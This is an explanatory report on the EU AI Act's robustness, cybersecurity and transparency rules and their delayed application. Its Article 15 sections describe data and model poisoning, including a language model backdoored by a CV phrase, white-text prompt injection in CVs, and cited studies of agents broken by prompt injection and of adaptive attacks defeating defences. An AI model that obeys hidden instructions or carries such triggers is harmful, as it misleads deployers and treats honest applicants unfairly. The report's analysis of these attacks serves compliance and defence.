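# The EU AI Act's security, robustness and transparency requirements and how they are enforced

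## What the AI Act covers, whom it binds and when it applies

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI systems that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and places separate duties on companies that develop the large models behind many AI products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide (*AI Act*). Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without national laws to implement it.

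The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, six days before the largest stage was due. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, so a lot of older guidance gives outdated dates.

### Product-safety law, applied to software

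The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems through the general scheme the EU has used for decades for lifts, toys and medical devices. The law sets out essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into measurable technical detail. Before sale, the manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, or an independent assessor does so for riskier products, and the manufacturer puts the CE mark on it. National authorities then monitor the market and can order dangerous products to be withdrawn.

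Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to build the software to meet Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, document how it did so, and complete a conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) before selling it. After customers start using the software, the company must keep collecting information on its performance and correct any problems. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, can demand the documentation.

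The Act itself contains few numbers. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but it specifies none. Providers looking for them will turn to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that their systems meet the requirements the standard covers. Late standards therefore do more damage here than they would under a law that people could apply from its text alone.

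Product safety is an imperfect model for regulating AI. It is much harder to establish whether a hiring program has treated an applicant unfairly than whether a lift can hold its load, partly because, as the European Commission notes, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.

### Systems, models, providers and deployers

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the amended Act with every change marked. Article 3 of the Act contains the definitions, a few of which determine which obligations apply to whom.

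An *AI system* is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after release, but it doesn't have to. The definition covers more than machine learning, since the list of system types that the AI Omnibus added for assessors includes symbolic AI and expert systems, which derive their outputs from stored knowledge and rules.

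A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The large language model underneath a chatbot is an example. The chatbot, with its interface and settings, is an AI system. The Act regulates the two separately, so a company that develops the model and also sells the chatbot has both sets of duties.

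The *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Most of the requirements on security, robustness and documentation fall on the provider because only the provider controls the design.

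Under Article 25, a company takes over as provider of another firm's system if, for instance, it changes the system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It is exempt from this duty if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

*Placing on the market* means the first supply of a system or model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, paid or free. For systems, the Act also applies to *putting into service*, which covers supply directly to a deployer for first use and a provider's own use. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before either event, except for testing in real-world conditions.

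A provider that places a system on the EU market has the same duties whether it is based in California, Shenzhen or Lyon. The AI Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output inside the EU. Its exemptions are mostly based on purpose. They cover military, defence and national security uses, systems that exist solely for scientific research, and private use by individuals. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency duties of Article 50.

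### The risk tiers

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend mainly on what people will use it for. The Commission depicts them as a pyramid with four levels. Most systems, such as spam filters, are at the bottom level and have almost no obligations. General-purpose models are covered by a separate set of rules outside the pyramid.

The AI Act prohibits nine practices, by the European Commission's count. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the use of AI to read emotions at work or school. The AI Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

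That ban covers more than apps sold for the purpose. The provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification. The European Union's legislators listed refusal training, prompt guardrails and output filters as possible safeguards, and whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on foreseeable attempts to get around them. Image generators therefore already face a narrow legal test of resistance to misuse, a year before the general robustness requirement applies to the first high-risk systems.

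The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is built for a use listed in Annex III, unless its provider can document that it poses no significant risk. The listed uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and remote biometric identification. A system is also high-risk if one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I covers it, either as a product or as a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

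The AI Omnibus narrowed the Annex I route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component. A component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever purpose the provider intended for it.

The Act also treats the two sections of Annex I differently. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements alongside their own sector's law. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and equivalent requirements are to come later through sector rules. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and requires the Commission to add the corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the sectors left in Section A, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which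 of the Act's duties it can limit because sector law already gives equal protection.

All high-risk systems to which the Act applies directly must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2:

- Article 8: comply with all the requirements, in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: run a risk management system throughout the system's life, including testing before release.
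- Article 10: train, validate and test on relevant, representative data, and examine the data for bias.
- Article 11: write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12: build the system so that it automatically logs events.
- Article 13: make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions for use.
- Article 14: design it so that people can oversee it effectively.
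- Article 15: achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act covers robustness and security in one article and spreads transparency over several. Most of the transparency it requires is towards deployers and authorities. Articles 11 to 13, for example, do not require providers to give information to a job applicant whom hiring software rejects.

**Transparency-only systems.** A shop's customer-service chatbot is in none of the tiers above, but Article 50 requires that people be able to know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties can apply in addition to others. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet both Article 50 and the high-risk requirements.

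**General-purpose models.** A company that offers a language model for other firms to build on must, among other duties, document the model and give those firms information about it. These duties apply whether the firms use the model for poetry or for credit scoring.

**Models with systemic risk.** Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra safety and security duties. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm that arises from such capabilities and can spread through the many products built on one model. For example, a leading model could help attackers break into many computer networks at once. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, exceeds a set threshold.

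### What the AI Omnibus postponed, and why

"Omnibus" is the EU's label for packages that simplify existing law. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, lists ten of them since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defence. The Commission proposed the AI amendments on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on the AI text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July.

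The compliance date for the high-risk rules has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026). The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and the obligations of providers and deployers.

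The European Union's legislators said they postponed the original date because technical standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet general requirements with no agreed way of showing that they did, and the legislators judged the cost of this too high to justify keeping the timetable.

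The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), voiced concern over the delay given how fast AI was changing, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, such as transparency. The final law did not exempt Article 13 or any other high-risk requirement from the delay. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the two bodies also asked whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty. The adopted text has fixed dates.

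Campaigners saw industry influence behind the delay. The journalist Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, in which business groups accounted for 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 and NGOs for 16%. These figures are evidence about who had access, but they don't show that the official reason for the delay was a pretext. The data protection bodies asked to keep the old date only for "certain obligations", rather than asking for no delay at all.

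The start date for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement could not begin until August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*. Article 50 also started on schedule, on 2 August 2026, except that providers whose generators were on the market before that day had four more months to start marking output. Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended on 2 December.

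The legislators softened one duty that had applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the change rolled back nothing already in force, which is right about the dates but not about this duty.

| Date | What applies from then | Status in early December 2026 |
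|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; the duty on staff knowledge of AI | In application |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | In application |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission; Article 50 transparency duties | In application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators marketed before 2 August 2026 | In application |
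| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 | Scheduled |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems | Scheduled |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products | Scheduled |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | Scheduled |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's rules for older components of large EU databases, such as the Visa Information System | Scheduled |

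### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply stays outside them for as long as its design does not change significantly, although the Act's prohibitions still apply to it. The law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out early on, in *The AI Act*, that this departs from product-safety laws, which normally set a deadline after which nobody may sell non-compliant goods.

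The AI Omnibus settled that the exemption for systems already on the market depends on the date when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market or entered service. If a manufacturer sells one unit of a diagnostic device in July 2028, it can keep selling identical devices in 2029 and 2035 with no additional obligations or certificates under the AI Act. If the design changes significantly, the exemption ends and the provider must comply in full, including by completing a conformity assessment.

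The postponement also protects more high-risk systems, because the cut-off moves with the start dates. Hogan Lovells described the original Act as protecting high-risk systems marketed before 2 August 2026. On the natural reading of the amended text, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, which gives companies an extra sixteen months and two years respectively.

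Critics object that this rewards early release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that it gives companies a reason to rush systems to market, especially the riskier ones, since those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of hiring software, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it is marketed before 2 December 2027 and nobody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected that a large share of the high-risk systems marketed before that date would never have to comply. According to Reed Smith, the data protection bodies objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021.

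According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the original legislators wanted legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and no sudden loss of systems that people already rely on. But they required providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. This should cover older software for deciding on welfare claims or sorting asylum applications. No such deadline applies to older systems used for private hiring or credit scoring.

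It is hard to see why those reasons justify a permanent exemption rather than a long deadline. Article 111 sets deadlines for other older products. Providers of general-purpose models marketed before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. Hogan Lovells compared high-risk systems with general-purpose models and found the rationale for treating them differently unclear.

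How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as "significant changes". The original recital equates the term with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no list of foreseen changes to compare with. The rule about units is also awkward, because it suits a scanner manufactured in identical copies better than an online service that its provider updates every week.

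Hogan Lovells noted that software develops so quickly that many older systems might soon be redesigned or dropped, and that authorities could read the vague wording strictly. It also noted that many high-risk systems do one specific job and may never need a new design. If a provider replaces the language model underlying a hiring tool, that probably counts as a relevant design change. It is much less clear whether the same is true when a bank refits a credit-scoring model each year on fresh data and leaves the design otherwise untouched, and the amended text does not settle the question.

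## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, cope with faults and withstand attacks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which breaks Articles 9 to 15 into single requirements, counts eight in Article 15's five paragraphs and links the article to a wider range of AI-specific risks than any of the others. None of the eight sets a numerical threshold. No authority has applied them yet, because the article does not apply to any high-risk system until December 2027.

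### The five paragraphs

Under the general standard in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Consistency is a separate concern because a system's performance can decline even when its code stays the same. For example, a credit-scoring model trained on data from 2026 borrowers may make more errors in 2029 because the borrowers are different. The Act does not define "lifecycle", so it is unclear whether the duty ends when the provider stops issuing updates or when the last customer stops using the system. However, providers must state the system's expected lifetime in the instructions for use, and an authority would probably start from that.

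Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, rather than providers, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with metrology bodies and others. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, and a duty to "encourage" is weak. A research paper, *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), already matches the Act's requirements with existing tests for large language models, including several for robustness and consistency. It calls for more research on the cybersecurity of the most capable models. The Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) also includes plans for a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors such as energy, health and finance can test AI.

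Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric can matter more than the figure. If 100 of 10,000 loan applications are fraudulent, a system that never flags any is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, and *recall*, the share of cases needing a flag that the system catches, are more informative here. Improving one often makes the other worse, so the provider has to know which errors do more harm. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video filter for children, which should have high precision in the videos it lets through, because losing some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms and prioritize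 recall.

For robustness, paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans. A patient monitor might have a second sensor as a backup in case the first one fails. As a fail-safe, it might sound an alarm and leave the decision to a nurse if the two sensors disagree.

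*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns this general wording into checks for an assessor. The assessor would check whether the provider has tested the system under extreme loads and in unusual cases, whether anything monitors the incoming data for shifts, and whether the provider has deliberately caused faults in a realistic environment to see how the system responds.

Under paragraph 4, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if software that selects benefit claims for investigation begins by sending investigators mostly to one neighbourhood, they will find most of their fraud there, and the software will learn from the results to send them back. On a narrow reading, the duty applies only to systems that update themselves, but a provider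 that retrains a fixed model each year on the past year's investigations creates the same loop more slowly. Article 10 covers that case at least in part, because it requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

Paragraph 5 is about cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must address five AI-specific problems:

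- *Data poisoning* is tampering with training data. For example, a fraudster slips invented loan records into a bank's training set so that its credit model learns to trust applicants from one shell company.
- *Model poisoning* is tampering with pre-trained components. For example, an attacker publishes a free language model that behaves normally until a CV contains a certain phrase, and a hiring-software company builds its product on it.
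- *Adversarial examples*, also called model evasion, are inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. For example, an applicant adds white text on a white background that instructs the software to rank her first.
- *Confidentiality attacks* extract information. For example, an outsider queries a diagnostic system thousands of times and works out from its confidence scores that a certain patient's record was in the training data.
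- *Model flaws* are weaknesses in the model itself. For example, exam-marking software overrates long essays, and a tutoring company teaches its pupils to pad.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists hidden white text, or "white-fonting", among the attacks on hiring tools. White-fonting is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read.

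The words "where appropriate" allow for differences between systems. An expert system built on hand-written rules, for instance, has no training data to poison. Other parts of the list are harder to interpret. The Act does not define a flaw, which is a weakness that an attacker exploits rather than an attack. Confidentiality attacks fit poorly with the paragraph's first sentence, which concerns attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data has altered none of these. Providers probably must guard against confidentiality attacks anyway, because the list explicitly includes them.

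### How risk management sets the appropriate level

The Act does not set a general level of robustness or security that systems must meet. Each provider has to determine the level through the risk management system required by Article 9, because Article 8 requires providers to take risk management into account when they meet the other requirements.

Suppose a provider sells software that ranks job applications with a language model. The provider first identifies the risk that some applicants will use hidden text to manipulate the ranking, and that honest applicants will lose interviews as a result. It then estimates how likely and serious this is, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

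Next, Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, for instance by making the software read only text that is visible on a printed page. For the risk that remains, the provider adds controls where appropriate, such as a warning when a single sentence sharply changes a candidate's rank. It must also inform the employer about the remaining weakness and, where appropriate, offer training. Before release, the provider tests the software against metrics and thresholds that it chose in advance. After release, it repeats the analysis with data from actual use.

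The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 does not specify who decides this, but in practice the provider will judge first, and an assessor or a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

An appropriate level of robustness is therefore one that leaves an acceptable risk. "Acceptable" is also vague, but an authority can examine how the provider justified the risk. If a provider accepts a system that fails in three out of ten attacked cases, it should explain in its risk file what harm those failures could do and why that is tolerable. The same failure rate might be acceptable in a tool that suggests candidates for a recruiter to review, but unacceptable in one that rejects them automatically.

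Under Article 9(3), providers need to consider only risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Prompt injection probably falls within this duty even if it has no complete cure, because a provider could reduce the risk by choosing a different model, stopping the software from rejecting anyone without a human decision, or warning customers about the problem.

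Providers also have to balance conflicting requirements. Tamponi and colleagues mention batch normalisation, a training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance, so a provider may give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs for better resistance to attack if it can justify the choice.

### Problems in the wording

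*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with machine learning research and finds several mismatches between them.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental and deliberate disturbances, but Article 15 of the AI Act covers accidents under robustness in paragraph 4 and attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A misdiagnosis is a robustness problem if the patient moved and blurred the scan, but a cybersecurity problem if an intruder altered it, even if the model makes the same mistake. The distinction has legal consequences because the two paragraphs set different standards, and because compliance with another EU law can satisfy the cybersecurity requirement but not the robustness requirement.

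Not all later writers follow this division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended while users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards. Article 15 treats such attempts as a cybersecurity matter, if it covers them at all. Paragraph 5 covers only "unauthorised third parties", and a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is allowed to upload it. Excluding the hidden instructions for that reason would be odd, since attackers often deliver adversarial examples through ordinary input. An employee of the deployer who manipulates the system is a harder case, because that person is an authorised user and arguably not a third party.

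A provider cannot ignore the employee in either case, since Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. More broadly, *Regulating AI Agents* finds that Article 15's list of vulnerabilities is a poor fit for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code with little supervision, and that Article 9 fills part of the gap.

Nolte and colleagues also noted the difference between an "appropriate" level in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Read literally, paragraph 4 requires the most resilience that technology allows, at any cost. A more natural reading is that paragraph 1 limits paragraph 4, so that a company selling CV-sorting software doesn't need three parallel data centres. A court could still apply paragraph 4 literally.

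*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that "appropriate" is weaker than "state of the art" and out of line with two other EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of digital products) and the NIS2 Directive (on the security of essential services). The contrast seems overstated, because both laws also call for a level of security appropriate to the risks, and Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers to take the state of the art into account.

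Article 3 defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, but does not define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness means little without specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. For a medical imaging system, these may include a different scanner model, patient size or radiation dose. For a system that reads text, they may be typing errors, substituted words or a change of style. Protection against deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

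These differences are a good reason not to write one figure into the law. But without one, providers must set their own thresholds, and two companies with nearly identical products could choose very different ones. Tamponi and colleagues warn of arbitrary choices and want sector-specific technical standards to limit them. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* shows how little help providers had in November 2026. It asks them which numerical thresholds correspond to appropriate levels of robustness and cybersecurity, but leaves the answers to them. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), separate guidelines on the requirements themselves will follow.

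Article 15 applies to AI systems, but most research on robustness concerns models, as Nolte and colleagues point out. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk if a reliable filter or a person would catch its mistakes, or understate it if the software around the model passes on the wrong data.

The split also affects who has to fix what. If the hiring-software company rents a language model from a large developer, the tendency to obey hidden instructions lies in the model, which the company can neither inspect nor retrain. As the provider of the high-risk system, the company must still meet Article 15. The developer has its own duties under the rules for general-purpose models, which for the most capable models include protecting them against theft, but those duties do not guarantee that the model suits a particular hiring tool.

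The AI Omnibus amended Article 25(4) to help with this. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The paragraph doesn't expressly require the supplier to fix weaknesses or announce changes to the model. A careful provider would ask for both, since a model update can invalidate earlier test results, but a small company may have little power to insist.

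### Measuring robustness

Nolte and colleagues distinguish accuracy on clean data from accuracy on perturbed data. A common measure of the second is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under every perturbation the tester has chosen to allow. For example, the tester might allow up to three words in a CV to be replaced without changing its meaning.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier sorts job applications into suitable and unsuitable. Its provider tests it on 10,000 applications, first unaltered and then under attack. The versions allowed in the attack include the unaltered application, so any application misclassified in the first test also counts as an error in the second.

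| Measure | Cases | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 9,400 of 10,000 | 94.0% | 93.5% to 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 7,100 of 10,000 | 71.0% | 70.1% to 71.9% |
| Correct answers that the attack overturned | 2,300 of 9,400 | 24.5% | 23.6% to 25.3% |

The confidence interval shows how much chance in selecting the test cases could have changed the result. For a share p measured on n cases, it is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.71 and n = 10,000, the square root is about 0.0045, so the margin is 0.9 percentage points.

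Suppose the provider had set a threshold of 70% robust accuracy before the test. With 10,000 cases, the whole interval lies above the threshold, though only just. With 1,000 cases and the same 71% result, the interval would run from 68.2% to 73.8%, and the provider could not be confident that the system had passed. A useful threshold therefore needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a percentage. The term "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 seems to leave room for such a rule, but the Article does not require any particular level of confidence.

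Average robust accuracy can also hide lower accuracy for some groups. If 500 of the applicants have foreign degrees and the classifier stays correct under attack for 300 of them, robust accuracy for this group is 60%, well below the average. The interval is wide, from 55.7% to 64.3%, because the group is small. To make reliable statements about small groups, a provider has to include enough of their members in the test.

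The intervals do not account for untried attacks. Robust accuracy concerns every allowed change, but there are usually too many to check, so testers search for the most damaging ones. If they miss some, true robust accuracy is lower than the test result. The 71% is therefore best read as an upper limit, and a better attack could show that the real figure is 60% or 40%. For some models and kinds of change, mathematical methods can prove a minimum, though it is often low.

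Attackers can often try again after they fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1−(1−p)^k. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1−0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
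| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the overall risk at 1% over 100 attempts, a provider would need to hold an attacker's chance of success to about one in 10,000 per attempt. It can also reduce the number of attempts. An employer that accepts one CV per applicant gives an attacker far fewer chances than a public website that scores any document within seconds. Account checks, limits on use and alerts after repeated failures are therefore part of a system's resistance to attack, although a test of the model alone would not measure them.

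Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But the 1% success rate might also come from a few inputs that always work and many that never do, so repeating a failed input would achieve nothing. The formula is a rough guide to how quickly small risks add up. To get the actual figure, testers have to let attackers try repeatedly and count the successes.

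### What attackers achieved in tests

Published tests suggest that language models make Article 15 harder to meet. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, of which more than 60,000, or just over 3%, made an agent violate its rules. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The researchers then tried some of the most effective attacks on 19 models, and nearly all of the models broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

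Defences that do well in their developers' tests may still fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

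Poisoning may also take less effort than a provider would expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

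All three studies date from 2025 and tested general language models and agents, so their figures do not transfer directly to a hiring tool or a credit model on sale in 2027. Their lessons about testing apply more broadly. An attack's success rate per attempt means little unless the provider also states how many attempts it expects. A defence tested only against a fixed list of known attacks has not been seriously tested, because real attackers will adapt to it. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, even when they make up a tiny share of the data, the provider needs to know where the data and the pre-trained components came from.

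Providers of many systems built on language models may be unable to make successful attacks rare enough through the model alone. An appropriate level would then depend mostly on limiting what a successful attack can do. The hiring company could have the software score each CV separately, so that hidden text in one cannot affect the others, and prevent it from sending emails or rejecting candidates. An authority would need to assess these safeguards as well as the model's resistance to attack, and a list of safeguards would not show whether they work.

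### When compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

Many high-risk AI systems are also subject to the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers, connected door locks, browsers and operating systems. To avoid double work, a high-risk system covered by both laws can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

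Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the rule, which sets three conditions. The product must meet the essential requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet those in Part II, on handling vulnerabilities. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

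The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises only the first two conditions, but the third is especially important for AI. A manufacturer could encrypt its data, control access and fix software bugs promptly, and still sell a model that any applicant can manipulate with hidden text. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, the manufacturer's security risk assessment should therefore consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers another way to demonstrate security against these attacks, but they must still address them.

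The AI Omnibus added the rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). EU legislators wanted to make the rule more visible and stated that the relationship between the two laws should not change. The new paragraph refers to the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, so the third condition still applies.

This route does not cover accuracy and robustness, which stay entirely under the AI Act. A manufacturer with flawless security documentation must still show that its system makes few enough mistakes and copes with faults. The conformity assessment also generally follows the AI Act's procedure, according to Taylor Wessing.

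Some high-risk systems cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act route because they fall outside that Act. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* lists medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices as excluded. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers cloud services that support a function of a product, such as the remote management of a smart lock. A purely online service, such as a hiring tool that customers use only through a web browser, probably falls outside the Act, so its provider would have to demonstrate cybersecurity directly under Article 15.

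Where the route is available, it is still incomplete. European standards bodies published the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act on 18 November 2026. It contains general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, and more than 30 further standards are in preparation. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on high-risk AI systems applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to the first high-risk systems.

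## Documentation, instructions, human oversight and labelling of AI content

The AI Act's transparency rules are meant to give authorities the records they need to check high-risk systems, tell deployers how to use those systems properly, and let people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at something it made. Article 50, which covers the public, already applies, but Articles 11 to 14, which cover authorities and deployers, do not apply yet.

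| Audience | What they get | Who is responsible | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| Authorities | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider builds the logging; whoever controls the logs keeps them | At least six months |
| Deployers | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
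| Deployers | Means of human oversight (Article 14) | Provider designs them; deployer may carry out some | As long as the system is in use |
| The public | Notices, machine-readable marks and labels (Article 50) | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | No retention period; notices and labels are due by the first interaction or exposure |

### Records for authorities

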